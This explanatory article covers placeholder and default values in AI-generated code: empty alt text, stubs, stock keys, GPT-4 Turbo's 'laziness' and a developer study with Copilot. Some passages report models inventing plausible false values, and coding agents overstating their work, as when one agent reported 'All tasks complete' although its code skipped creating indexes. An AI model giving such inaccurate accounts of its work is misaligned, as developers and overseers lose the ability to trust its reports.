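# Placeholder and default values in AI-generated code, and why developers accept them without review

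## What are placeholder and default values in generated code?

A placeholder in computer code is a stand-in that somebody should replace before the code goes into use. An empty image description is one, and so are a comment reading "Add your text here" and a function that has a name but no contents. A default value is a working value that a tool supplied, such as a stock password, and it stays in force unless somebody changes it. (HTML, the language of web pages, also has an attribute called `placeholder`, the grey hint inside an empty text box. That is a separate thing.)

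Programmers wrote placeholder and default values long before AI. Now an AI coding tool can write them, and the developer who adds the code to a project may never have read those lines. The closest studies come from web accessibility, which means making websites usable for people with disabilities. Researchers there saw developers submit pages with the image descriptions still empty.

### How generated code enters a project

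As a developer types, a code completion tool suggests code at the cursor in dimmed text, which the documentation for VS Code, a widely used code editor, calls ghost text. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion. The suggestion comes from a large language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text and code. According to the *Application card* for Copilot, a coding assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, the software collects the code around the cursor and snippets from other open tabs, sends them to the model as a prompt, and displays the result. The suggestion enters the file only if the developer accepts it, and GitHub makes the developer responsible for reviewing it first.

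A chat assistant answers a request with code and an explanation. The developer copies the code or applies it with a click, but the explanation, which may include advice to replace a placeholder, stays in the chat window. *Tab to Autocomplete* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer asking Copilot to label the images on a page. Copilot returned code containing `alt=imgAlt` and the comment "Add this line". Only the explanation included the advice to replace the name with a real description, and as the paper prints the exchange, the name appears there as `imageAlt`, which doesn't match the code.

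A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself until it finishes a task. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that works in the background in its own temporary environment, where it can change code and run the project's automated tests. It can then open a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging. Agents inside an editor change the developer's local files directly.

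Acceptance means taking generated code into the project, whether or not anybody has read it. Verification means checking that the code does what is needed, and it can happen before acceptance, long afterwards, or never. A developer can accept anything from part of a line, with a completion tool, to changes across many files, with an agent.

### The kinds of stand-in

Some stand-ins are easy to recognise as unfinished. An instruction comment tells the developer what to do. *CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Copilot: `alt = "" // Add your text here`. The two slashes begin a comment, which is for human readers and has no effect when the program runs. A dummy name, such as `imgAlt`, refers to something the developer still has to define. A comment such as "rest of code here" marks an omitted passage, which the model did not write out again. This works as an ellipsis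 in a chat window, but a developer who pastes the answer over an entire existing file deletes the omitted lines.

A stub is a function that does not yet do its intended work. The simplest stubs are empty, like the `sumNumbers` function that VS Code gives beginners to fill in with Copilot. Others return a fixed value, like an `isPaymentValid` function whose only line is `return true`. A reader has to look at the code inside that function to see that it is a stub.

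The remaining kinds can pass for finished code. An empty value, such as `alt=""` without a comment, is sometimes correct. A working default lets the program run without changes. For example, a web application might start with debug mode on, so that errors produce detailed reports, or sign its login cookies with a stock secret key that the model wrote into the file. Both are convenient on the developer's own machine, but on a public server the error reports can expose the program's internals, and anyone who knows the key can forge a login. The last kind is an invented but plausible value, such as a support telephone number that belongs to nobody. GitHub's card for Copilot uses the usual term, hallucination, for output that sounds plausible but is false or has no basis in the context. An invented value is a placeholder only in the sense that a real value belongs in its place. Nothing in the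 code marks it as temporary, and the model may have produced it the same way as the correct lines around it.

### One image, written seven ways

Suppose a local news site runs a story about a flood, with a photograph of water covering the road beside a bridge. The file is called `photo-17.jpg`. HTML puts a picture on the page with an `img` element, and the element's `alt` attribute holds the alt text, the written description that a screen reader speaks to a blind user. A finished version would be:

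`<img src="photo-17.jpg" alt="Flood water covers the road at the north end of the bridge">`

The table shows this alongside six other versions. The one with curly brackets is from React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, where the brackets make the program look up a variable.

| The `alt` attribute | What a screen reader user hears | What a sighted tester sees | If the picture fails to load |
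|---|---|---|---|
| The finished description | The description | The photograph | The description |
| No `alt` at all | Nothing, or the file name, depending on the screen reader | The photograph | Some sign that an image is missing |
| `alt=""`, with or without a comment beside it | Nothing | The photograph | Possibly no trace of it |
| `alt="Add your text here"` | "Add your text here" | The photograph | "Add your text here" |
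| `alt="photo-17.jpg"` | The file name | The photograph | The file name |
| `alt="Tourists cross the bridge at sunset"` | A fluent, false description | The photograph | The false description |
| `alt={imgAlt}`, with `imgAlt` never defined | Nothing, because the element never appears | An error, with part or all of the page gone | The same error |

The third column is nearly uniform because browsers display a loaded image the same way whether its alt text is full, empty or absent. This rule is in *Embedded content*, a chapter of the HTML standard maintained by WHATWG. A developer who opens the page to check for the photograph will see it, but would have to block the image, inspect the code or turn on a screen reader to notice the alt text.

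### What a screen reader does with missing, empty and meaningless alt text

*Decorative Images*, a tutorial from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main web accessibility guidelines (WCAG), recommends empty alt text for images that add no information, such as borders, spacers, or a drawing of a crocus next to a link whose text already mentions crocuses. Describing these aloud would only add clutter. Browsers build an accessibility tree, a version of the page for assistive software, and in most modern browsers an empty `alt` removes the image from that tree, according to the reference site HTML5 Accessibility (Firefox is the exception). A blind reader of the flood story hears the paragraphs before and after the photograph, with no hint that there was anything between them.

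An empty `alt` string can be a placeholder, but it can also be a correct value. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025) requires it for an icon beside a label with the same meaning, or for a company's logo beside the company's name. It also allows an empty `alt` for a plain portrait of a president next to a story about her, since her face may add nothing to the news. Whether an image is decorative depends on why it is on the page, and W3C leaves that judgement to the page's author alone. If someone deletes the comment "Add your text here" from the flood photograph but keeps the empty string, nobody reading that line can tell whether the description was forgotten or left out on purpose.

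A missing `alt` attribute, by contrast, signals under the HTML standard that the image may be important and that no text for it exists. W3C's *Techniques for WCAG 2.0* (2012) treats the omission as a failure, and warns that a file name read aloud is a poor substitute because it may not describe anything. Screen readers handle the omission differently. PowerMapper's *img without alt* (2025), a set of compatibility tests by a company that sells website-checking software, tried an image called `1234.png` in screen readers with their default settings. Current versions of NVDA and JAWS, two screen readers for Windows, skipped it. Apple's VoiceOver on the Mac read out "One thousand, two hundred and thirty four PNG, image", and VoiceOver on the iPhone added words it recognised in the picture.

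For many Windows users, then, missing and empty alt text both result in silence. An accessibility checker, a program that tests a page or its code against accessibility rules, treats them differently. W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name*, a rule for such tests, fails an image with no `alt` and passes one with `alt=""`. It also fails `alt=" "`, which contains a single space. The empty string is therefore a worse placeholder than no attribute at all, which the checker would at least detect. W3C notes that an empty `alt` conveys the author's intention that the image is decoration, and that authors make mistakes. With generated code, there may have been no intention to convey if the model produced the empty string and a developer accepted it by pressing Tab.

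Meaningless alt text is easier for listeners to notice. W3C's *Technique F30* counts alt text as a failure if it cannot replace the image without losing information or function, with examples such as "spacer", "picture 1" and "Oct.jpg". When PowerMapper's *Heading is img alt=filename* put such an image inside a heading, the screen reader NVDA spoke the number in the file name in full, followed by "dot PNG". The listener gets no useful description, but does learn that an image exists and that somebody neglected it. Software can also catch such text. GitHub's *Your alt text passes automated checks. That doesn’t mean it’s any good* describes rules that detect file names, single generic words such as "image", and leftovers such as "TODO" or "tbd" from the text alone.

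Those rules cannot catch the mention of tourists at sunset, because the sentence is grammatical, specific and about a bridge. Only someone who can compare the words with the photograph can find the error, and the person who depends on the words cannot make that comparison.

### Loud and silent stand-ins

Of the faulty versions in the table, only the one in the bottom row causes an error message. JavaScript raises a ReferenceError when a program tries to read a variable that does not exist, as O'Reilly's *ReferenceError* notes, so the developer sees the error the first time that part of the page runs. The other faulty versions produce silent defects, which are faults that cause no error message and no failed test.

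Whether a placeholder fails loudly depends as much on the surrounding code as on the placeholder itself. If a React component lists `imgAlt` among its inputs and no page supplies a value, the variable exists but has no value, so React leaves out the attribute and the photograph appears without alt text. In a plain HTML file, `alt=imgAlt` without quotation marks is legal, and a screen reader speaks the variable's name. A hurried repair can also hide the problem, because the quickest way to remove the ReferenceError is to define `imgAlt` as an empty string. Copilot has produced similar code unprompted. On a poster for their 2024 study, Mowar and colleagues show a snippet that sets a variable named `alt` to the empty string, with the comment "add alt-text here", and passes it to the image a few lines later as `alt={alt}`, which looks complete when read on its own.

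The other kinds also fail either loudly or silently. A stub that raises a "not implemented" error fails loudly, though only once something calls it, while a payment check that contains only `return true` silently approves every payment. Omitted code fails loudly if the rest of the program needs the missing functions. If the missing lines validated a form's input, the form still works but accepts invalid data. Stock keys and debug mode are silent almost by definition, since they make the application work.

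Silent stand-ins are therefore more likely to reach finished software. Nearly every developer checks code by running it, which lets them find and remove the loud stand-ins but not the silent ones. Even if a tool wrote equal numbers of each, most of those left in the finished code would be silent.

### Stubs and TODO comments before AI

Code editors inserted placeholders for years before language models did. When a Java programmer declares that a class will provide certain methods, the Eclipse editor can create the missing ones, each with the comment "TODO Auto-generated method stub" and, if the method has to return something, a filler such as `return null` or `return false`. The program then compiles and runs, and only the comment shows that the method is unfinished. For C#, Microsoft's Visual Studio instead inserts a line that raises a "not implemented" error. Toolmakers can therefore choose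 whether an unfinished method raises an error when it runs.

Programmers also leave such notes by hand. Software engineers use the term technical debt for a shortcut that saves time now but creates more work later. Researchers call the debt self-admitted when a comment in the code acknowledges the shortcoming, often with the word TODO or FIXME. This debt is convenient to study because a text search finds much of it, though the search can find only what somebody wrote down. The flood photograph's `alt=""` is self-admitted debt because a comment acknowledges it. If the comment were removed, the search would miss the shortcoming.

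The older stubs had an advantage over generated placeholders because programmers knew they were empty. A programmer who asks Eclipse for a method stub is asking for an empty method. Someone who asks Copilot to add image descriptions wants the descriptions, but gets an empty string in code that is otherwise ready to run.

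## Why do models write placeholders instead of real values?

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far, and the tool picks one of the more likely ones. This always produces some text, whether or not the prompt contains the information needed for a correct answer. For example, a closing quotation mark is a plausible continuation after `alt="`. It leaves the alt text empty, and a comment asking for a description can follow.

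### Values the prompt does not contain

Copilot's prompt for the flood story would include the file name `photo-17.jpg` and perhaps the headline, but not the picture. Copilot could not determine from that text whether the photograph shows the bridge, a rescue boat or the mayor. Many current models can describe a picture, but only if the tool sends it to them. A secret key would also be missing, because developers are supposed to keep real keys out of their code.

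Models write placeholders even when the prompt contains everything they need, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, tested 24 open models on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises. Each prompt gives a function's name, its inputs and a docstring describing what the function should do, and the model has to write the body. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, began 34.8% of the bodies with a placeholder comment such as `# Your code here`. Of the 21 models whose rates could be compared, 11 did this on at least a tenth of the exercises.

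To test whether models wrote placeholders because the exercises were too hard, the researchers blocked placeholder comments as opening lines and let the models continue with something else. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B then solved 14 exercises it had previously failed and failed 2 it had previously solved, which raised its score from 42.7% to 50%. Most of the other models gained little or nothing. In three models examined more closely, difficulty explained only 8 to 15% of the variation in how strongly an exercise attracted a placeholder, while surface features of the prompt, such as docstring length, explained 33 to 47%. These results suggest that models at least sometimes write placeholders when they could write working code.

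### Text already in the file

The rest of the file had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues put one extra function above the exercise. When that function was finished, nearly all the models went on to write code. When it was a stub, 20 of the 24 models wrote a stub on at least 96% of the exercises, almost always copying its exact form. Seed-Coder-8B, which had never written a placeholder under the plain prompt, wrote one 98% of the time after a stub.

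A single line at the top of the file changed how often models wrote stubs. With headers that suggested homework, the median model wrote stubs on 62% of exercises, compared with 18% for headers that suggested an answer key. Even changing `starter.py` to `solution.py` in a file path affected the rate. This is probably because a function with a description and no body can begin either a finished program or an exercise sheet, and the model continues whichever one the file resembles. Code editors often send the model the text below the cursor too, and a stub there also raised the rate in the four models tested this way.

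The researchers repeated the test on real files from GitHub. With a stub earlier in the file, the median model wrote a stub or left the body empty for 34.5% of functions, compared with 34.3% for the human programmers. The model matched the programmers closely, but a developer who requests a function body wants code. Where the programmer had written real code, an earlier stub raised the rate of wrongly generated stubs from 0.5% to 7.1%. The effect appeared only in code completion. When the researchers gave the exercises to three models as chat requests and let them answer freely, the stubs disappeared.

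TODO comments can steer a model in a similar way. In *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2024) took 380 TODO comments from public Python projects, each inside a function with a docstring. They had Copilot rewrite each function from three different prompts and judged by hand whether the new code still had the shortcoming the comment described.

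| What the prompt contained besides the function's name and inputs | New code free of the shortcoming (of 380) |
|---|---|
| The docstring | 82 |
| The docstring and the TODO comment | 66 |
| The docstring and the same comment without the word "TODO" | 99 |

OBrien and colleagues illustrate this with a function that divides two numbers. Copilot left out the zero check when given "TODO: check divide by zero", but included it when given only "check divide by zero". They explain that code near a TODO comment in the training data usually lacks the thing the comment mentions, so a model that continues the pattern leaves it out too, even when the developer means the comment as a request.

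Adding the TODO comment brought the shortcoming back in 29 of the 82 cases (35%) where Copilot had avoided it without the comment. The paper's summary gives that percentage for all 380 comments, which its own table does not support. The comment also helped in 13 other cases, so the net loss was 16 functions out of 380. The study used Copilot in its early years, and the labelling relied on human judgement about each function.

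### What the training code contains

One explanation is that models reproduce placeholders from their training data. Copilot once added the TODO comment "Should we copy the alphabet and gap character?" although nobody had asked about either, and OBrien and colleagues think similar code in the training data contained such comments. The same stock secret keys also recur across many generated programs, which suggests that they too come from training data.

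In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson asked GPT-4 for common web page components without mentioning accessibility, collected ten answers to each prompt and checked them by hand. One text field had a grey hint inside the box but no visible label. The answers improved greatly when the prompts included accessibility hints or examples of corrected code, and Gustafson infers that the training data has too few good examples. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the output, and the test covered forms and navigation rather than alt text.

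Zhang and colleagues found no placeholder comments opening any of the 23,617 functions with docstrings in a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub, which suggests that models don't write `# Your code here` simply because it is common in public code. About 3% of the functions were stubs of another kind, and these clustered. A function was a stub 12.6% of the time if its file contained another stub, and 0.4% of the time otherwise. The models may have learned that clustering, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B writes `# Your code here` even when its context contains no other function. Zhang and colleagues leave that question open. The phrase may be more common in the real training data than in the sample, because the sample excluded near-duplicate files and course templates are often near-duplicates.

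Empty alt text is easier to explain. `alt=""` is often correct, so a model could learn the pattern from good pages. But the code alone doesn't show whether an image is a decorative spacer or a photo of a flood, which would need a description.

### Long answers and the "laziness" of GPT-4 Turbo

Length is another possible cause. Every token takes computing time, model providers charge developers by the token, and each answer has a maximum length. A comment such as "rest of code here" saves hundreds of tokens. The best-known cases came in late 2023, soon after OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo.

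Users complained that the model had become lazy because it often left out parts of the code they asked for and put in comments like "implement method here". OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints in a post from ChatGPT's X account on 8 December 2023. The company said it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change was not intentional, and that model behaviour "can be unpredictable".

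A popular theory held that ChatGPT had learned from its training text that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that one developer got answers 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December rather than May, but it called the theory unproven. Semafor also pointed out that shorter answers saved OpenAI money, which would give the company a motive, but nobody produced evidence that it had acted on it.

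The most careful measurements came from Aider, a program that lets a language model edit a project's files. Its ordinary benchmark of 133 short exercises rarely triggered the problem. GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only the two or three exercises with the most code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a new benchmark designed to trigger it. The benchmark uses Python classes, which group related functions called methods. A script searched nine popular Python projects and found 89 long methods inside much longer classes. The model had to turn each method into a separate function outside its class. This is close to cutting and pasting, so any missing code was unlikely to mean that the task was too difficult.

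An automatic test then checked that the edited file was valid Python, that the new function existed, that it contained about as much code as the old method, and that the class had shrunk by about that amount. Checking the amount of code in the new function caught any answer that replaced the code with a comment.

Aider tested GPT-4 Turbo on 89 tasks using two formats for writing edits. Search/replace blocks, the older format, give the old lines followed by the new ones. Unified diffs, which programmers commonly use to exchange changes, put a minus sign before each line to remove and a plus sign before each line to add. With search/replace blocks, the model scored 20% and left lazy comments in 12 tasks. With unified diffs, it scored 61% and left them in 4. The score and the number of lazy comments measure different things. At 20%, the model failed about 71 tasks, most of them without a lazy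 comment, so bad edits and other errors must account for those failures.

Neither format requires the model to repeat the whole file, so length alone doesn't explain the drop from 12 to 4. Aider suggests that a diff resembles text for a program to read, whereas a comment like "add logic here" belongs in a message to a person. This explanation is a guess, though it would fit the finding that models imitate the type of document in front of them. Users had also been sharing emotional appeals, such as telling the model that they had no hands or would tip $2,000, but these worsened the scores in both formats.

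On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a new preview version that was meant to reduce laziness and, according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), completed tasks "more thoroughly". But Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that, on Aider's benchmark, the new version did better than the November one with search/replace blocks but worse with unified diffs, which remained the better format for both. In early February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, 2024). That April, Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reported that the next version scored 34% on the same benchmark, the lowest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a wide margin, and Aider kept the November version as its default. None of these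 accounts established why the laziness began.

### Four ways to handle a missing value

When a value is missing, a model can ask for it, leave a marked gap, invent something plausible, or look it up with a tool. For the flood photograph they compare like this:

| | Honesty | Interruption | How easily someone notices a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask: "What does `photo-17.jpg` show?" | Admits the gap | Work on that line waits for a reply | Easily, because the developer supplies the words |
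| Leave a marked gap: `alt=""` with a "TODO" comment | Admits the gap to anyone who reads the code | None now, but somebody has to come back | Easily while the comment is there, hardly at all once it has gone |
| Invent: "Tourists cross the bridge at sunset" | False, and looks finished | None | Only by comparing the words with the picture |
| Look it up: open the file and describe the picture | True if the description is right | A short delay, and perhaps a request for permission | As hard as with an invented description, though there should be fewer mistakes |

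A model's description of a placeholder can be accurate and still leave out what the developer most needs to know. Looking up the real value is clearly the best choice when it works, but the model can't or shouldn't look up some values. For a secret key, the usual solution is code that reads the key from the server's settings when the program starts and stops with an error if there is none, so the developer can see that the key is missing.

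Asking the developer for a real value suits a chat assistant better than a completion tool. Ghost text can only be inserted at the cursor, so a question would become a comment in the file. Developers would also tire of a tool that stopped to ask about every image on a page with sixty images.

When a model can't see an image, it is right to write a placeholder instead of inventing a description, because an obvious placeholder is more truthful and does less harm if nobody replaces it. A blind reader who hears "Add your text here" at least knows that a description is missing, while one who hears an invented description of tourists at sunset has a false belief and little reason to doubt it. Similarly, a customer who finds "PHONE NUMBER HERE" on a support page is annoyed, but an invented number could lead them to ring a stranger.

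This defence applies only to placeholders that are marked as such. Without its comment, `alt=""` wrongly identifies the flood photograph as decorative. Researchers have the same difficulty counting unfinished code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a label for stubs left by coding agents, which covers empty bodies, "not implemented" errors and TODO comments. A function that always returns the same value counts as a stub only if a comment or similar wording indicates that it is one, because otherwise the programmer may have intended it. The payment check that contains only `return true` would therefore count as finished.

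### What laboratories ask for, and when models ask questions

Published guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic favours complete work. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave, was released in May 2024, shortly after the GPT-4 Turbo episode. It asked models to prefer immediately usable output, such as code that runs, to partial results that leave work for the user. It also told them to ask when a request was markedly unclear, but to answer without asking by default when nobody was there to reply. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recommends asking when a request is truly ambiguous. On long unattended tasks, it suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone a question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also says that delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise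 is dishonest.

Completeness and honesty conflict when a value is missing. A rule that favours usable code, applied on its own, rewards inventing one because the page then looks finished. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether coding agents clarify a client's incomplete requirements. Its prompt addresses both aims by instructing the agent to choose something reasonable for any detail the client left open, then to "honestly identify anything unfinished" before delivery.

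In one benchmark, nearly all the models asked too few questions before writing code. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) gives models ambiguous programming tasks, each annotated with the number of question rounds it requires, and counts the questions they ask before they start coding. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than others, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities. Letting models reason at length before answering could improve the code, but they did not ask more questions and tended to resolve the ambiguity by inference instead. The models the benchmark names, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025.

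Two other projects try to build in the habit of asking users questions. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) places a small classifier in front of the coding model. If the classifier labels a request too vague, a second model writes questions for the user, and the answers go back to the classifier before any coding starts. *CONTRA* (2026) tries to avoid asking too many questions. It generates many candidates, removes those that fail checks on their meaning and on the program's behaviour, and asks the rest one at a time, stopping at a fixed limit or earlier if it has no reason to continue.

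These projects mostly address unclear requests, but a request for alt text can be clear and still not include the image. A classifier that looks for vague intentions could therefore fail to flag "Add a description to this image."

### How models behave in 2026

Omitted passages are no longer the main complaint about the strongest models, as they were in 2023. Coding agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still have trouble with what the developer left unsaid. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lists inferring a user's intent and respecting unstated constraints among models' weaknesses. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of changes to real projects, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A solution that breaks any essential criterion scores zero. The score covers correctness and design in general, so it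 does not show how many of the faults were placeholders.

Agents also write a report when they finish, and the report can hide a gap that the code would have revealed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts 235 claims that overstate what the agent's work achieved. In one case, an agent had to make sure that database tables had the same indexes, which speed up searches, however the tables were created. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But under one condition the code stopped before creating the indexes, and the agent had left no TODO comment about it.

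## What did developers do with placeholder alt text when researchers watched?

Mowar (2024), in *Accessibility in AI-Assisted Web Development*, suggested that an empty image description might help if it reminded the developer to write a real one. The suggestion followed a comparison of Copilot's code with human developers' code on six open-source websites. Mowar chose interface improvements that the developers had recently finished, restored the code to its earlier state, gave Copilot the original request and accepted every suggestion until Copilot had no more. Mowar then compared the result with the developers' version, assuming that they had worked without AI.

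Copilot consistently gave images an `alt` attribute but often left it empty, and the text it did write was usually irrelevant. Mowar's slides for a talk on the work include a description that Copilot wrote partly in Japanese, although the developer had used English. On a research portfolio, Copilot added unlabelled links to YouTube videos that nobody had supplied. It tried to imitate accessible patterns in a site's existing code but wrote inaccessible elements if there were none, much as models copy stubs from the surrounding file.

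These results were preliminary, and the paper gives no counts. They also can't show how developers react to an empty attribute, because Mowar accepted every suggestion by design. Mowar thought empty attributes might prompt developers to write alt text, and proposed to study whether this happens.

### Sixteen people and a concealed purpose

The study that followed found that developers left the attributes empty. *Tab to Autocomplete*, by Mowar and colleagues, gives a short account of it, and *CodeA11y*, by Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025), gives a longer one as the first of two studies. (The second tested a new tool on 20 other people.) Both papers describe the same 16 people, so they count as one piece of evidence. The participants' ages, sexes and experience match across the two papers, and Mowar's master's thesis, *Towards Automating Accessibility in Digital Authoring Workflows* (2025),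 draws on both for a chapter that describes a single 16-person study.

The researchers recruited mainly through their university, and nearly all the participants were students, aged 22 to 29. The longer paper calls them novices, but ten had several years of industry experience, some of it as interns, and all but one had used an AI coding assistant before. Fourteen of the 16 did not know the WCAG guidelines. The other two had heard of them but had no training and had never tried to build an accessible interface.

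Each participant worked on the real code of two websites, BBC News and Kubernetes, a project that makes software for running programs across many computers. The researchers adapted four tasks from requests in the two projects' public lists of issues:

- make a button more visible
- add a contact form
- add a section of linked top stories
- improve an image for search engines

Doing each one properly required some attention to accessibility, but the instructions did not say so. Real requests often leave it out too.

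Everyone did two tasks on one site with Copilot and two on the other site without it, and the researchers varied the order. People working without Copilot could search the web, with AI-generated results switched off. The researchers told participants that the study was about the usability of AI programming assistants. (The short paper describes one task as aiming at "improved accessibility", but this is probably the researchers' own label, since the same paper explains that they hid the purpose.)

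Each session lasted about 90 minutes. A researcher watched silently and moved people on if a task took more than 30 minutes. If anyone got stuck, the researcher helped without hinting at accessibility. The team recorded the screens, the conversations with Copilot, and actions such as pasting code or accepting a suggestion.

### What participants asked for, and what they submitted

None of the 16 developers asked Copilot for accessible code, including the two who knew the guidelines. Their requests were short and mostly about appearance or function, such as "add a grey patch". They used code completion when they already knew what they wanted to write, and the chat for syntax, explanations and templates.

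Mowar and colleagues quote parts of two conversations about images. One participant wrote, "I want to label the images or add relevant image descriptors". Copilot answered with `alt=imgAlt` and twice advised replacing the name.

The other participant asked Copilot to optimise the images on an article page for search engines by labelling or describing them. Copilot returned `imgAlt=imageDescription`. This time it explained that alt text helps when the connection is slow, the image's address is wrong, or the visitor uses a screen reader. In the printed part of its reply, Copilot did not mention that `imageDescription` also needs replacing.

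Copilot advised participants to adjust the descriptions by hand, but they pasted the code as it was and submitted pages with empty `alt` attributes. The longer paper also reports that they blindly accepted the empty string with the comment "Add your text here". Neither paper counts how many people did this, though the short one says that participants "frequently overlooked" the advice.

The two printed conversations don't show how the attributes came to be empty, because both contain a variable name instead of an empty string. Copilot most likely supplied the empty string itself, as it did in the snippet on Mowar and colleagues' poster, in which case the developer simply accepted a placeholder. A developer might also have pasted `imgAlt` and used an empty string to silence the resulting error, which would mean they had looked at the line but fixed the error instead of writing alt text.

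Participants did change other parts of Copilot's code. Some deleted a correct `<label>` element from a form field, which removed an accessibility feature. They also pressed backspace slightly more often with Copilot than without it, about 105 times compared with 93, which the researchers treat as a sign of corrections after pasting. With Copilot, they spent about 40% of their time outside the code editor, browsing the web or looking at the page they were building, and about 7% typing in the chat window.

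Copilot made little difference to speed. Participants averaged 28.9 minutes with it and 30.8 without. These times are apparently for each pair of tasks, since half an hour per task would add up to more than the 19 hours of video recorded from 16 people. Participants edited about 13 lines with Copilot and 10 without. Individual results varied widely, and the averages cover all the tasks, so they don't show how long anyone looked at an image description.

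### The scores

The researchers inspected the finished pages by hand and gave each task 0 for unacceptable work, 1 for work that needed improvement (the longer paper calls this "average") or 2 for good work. Alt text scored 0 if it was missing or uninformative, such as the single word "alt". It scored 1 if it contained fewer than three of four required details about the image, and 2 if it contained at least three. The short paper gives these means:

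| Task | What the researchers scored | Mean without Copilot | Mean with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve an image for search engines | Alt text | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Make a button more visible | Colour contrast | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Add a contact form | Form labels and keyboard navigation | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Add a section of linked stories | Descriptive link text | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The mean alt text score was 0.25 with Copilot, half the 0.5 without it. Each participant did the image task only once, so the comparison is between two groups of eight different people. The Copilot group scored two points in total and the other group scored four. If one more person in the Copilot group had written a good description, the groups would have tied.

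On the form task, the Copilot condition earned seven points and the other condition five, a gap as large as the one for alt text but in Copilot's favour. If these figures are evidence that Copilot harmed alt text, they are equally evidence that it helped with forms. Each condition earned 28 points across all four tasks.

The longer paper reports no statistically significant difference between working with and without Copilot. The groups were so small that only a very large effect could have reached significance, so this result doesn't show that Copilot was harmless. Even if all eight people with Copilot had failed the image task and half of those without it had passed, the difference would not have been significant. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would give a probability of about 0.08 for a difference at least that extreme arising by chance, and researchers usually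 require less than 0.05.

Most people did the image task badly. The eight participants with Copilot earned only two points in total, so at least six of them must have scored 0. At least four of the eight without Copilot must also have scored 0. Copilot's placeholders were therefore mostly not replacing good descriptions that people would otherwise have written.

The scores measure the quality of the alt text, so a score of 0 also doesn't identify a placeholder. It could mean an empty string from Copilot, an image with no `alt`, a useless word the participant typed, or a task left unfinished when time ran out. The evidence that people kept Copilot's placeholders is qualitative and comes from the recordings and the researchers' notes.

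### Why did they leave the descriptions empty?

Mowar and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to over-reliance, or accepting wrong or incomplete output because a tool produced it. They think participants often assumed that Copilot's code was correct and complete. The first printed conversation supports this, since Copilot had said that the code needed a further step. But in a survey after the tasks, only a quarter of participants said they trusted the accuracy of AI programming tools. About an eighth disagreed, and the rest were neutral. People can rely on a tool they say they don't trust, but the survey gives no sign of unusual faith in Copilot. Over-reliance on Copilot also can't explain why at least half of those working without it failed the same task.

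Ignorance of accessibility probably also explains a good deal of this behavior. Fourteen participants did not know the guidelines, and someone who has never heard a screen reader may regard alt text as optional. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the second conversation, where Copilot had just mentioned screen readers. An empty description is also useless to a search engine, so it does not meet the participant's own request, even if the participant never thinks of blind readers.

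The task instructions seem to have asked for image descriptions, though for the benefit of search engines. The two participants' prompts use nearly the same words about labelling images or adding "relevant" descriptions, which suggests that both copied them from the instructions. This weakens the defence that participants left out the descriptions because nobody had asked for them. That defence is more reasonable for the colour contrast and the form labels, which the instructions left for participants to work out. Copying the wording would also explain how someone could ask for a description without clearly understanding what it was for.

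Mowar and colleagues note that novices did check the things they cared about, such as the page's appearance. This fits the rest of the evidence better than general carelessness does. Participants spent much of their time away from the code, partly to look at the page, where a photograph with an empty `alt` looks finished. A form label is normally visible, so somebody trying to match the sample picture might notice it and delete it. Link text is also visible, and it scored close to full marks in both conditions. Colour contrast is a partial exception, because it is visible but scored low. Text can look readable to a sighted student in their twenties and still fall short of the 4.5:1 ratio that WCAG sets for normal text, and participants would have had to measure it to find out.

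The repair may also have been difficult. The   code on the poster is from React, which only the BBC site used. It belongs to a component, a reusable piece of a page, so a description typed into it could have applied to every picture that used the component. The proper fix would be to pass each picture's own description into the component, which requires some knowledge of how the site stores its articles. In trial runs before the study, the researchers had found the image task difficult, based on how long it took and how often people succeeded. A participant with a few minutes left might reasonably have moved on.

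The study also took place in a laboratory, with pages that nobody would publish, no colleague would review and no blind reader would visit. The participants believed they were helping to evaluate an AI assistant, so some may have thought their job was to show what Copilot could do instead of correcting its work. In a real project, a developer might take more care, or might take less because of a deadline.

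The evidence best supports the explanation that participants checked what they could see, and few knew enough to look for anything else. Over-reliance on Copilot may have contributed, but the study can't separate it from the other causes because every placeholder came from Copilot. A test of over-reliance would give some developers the same unfinished line from another source, such as a colleague's template, and see whether they were more likely to complete it.

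### Two developers who were looking for accessibility faults

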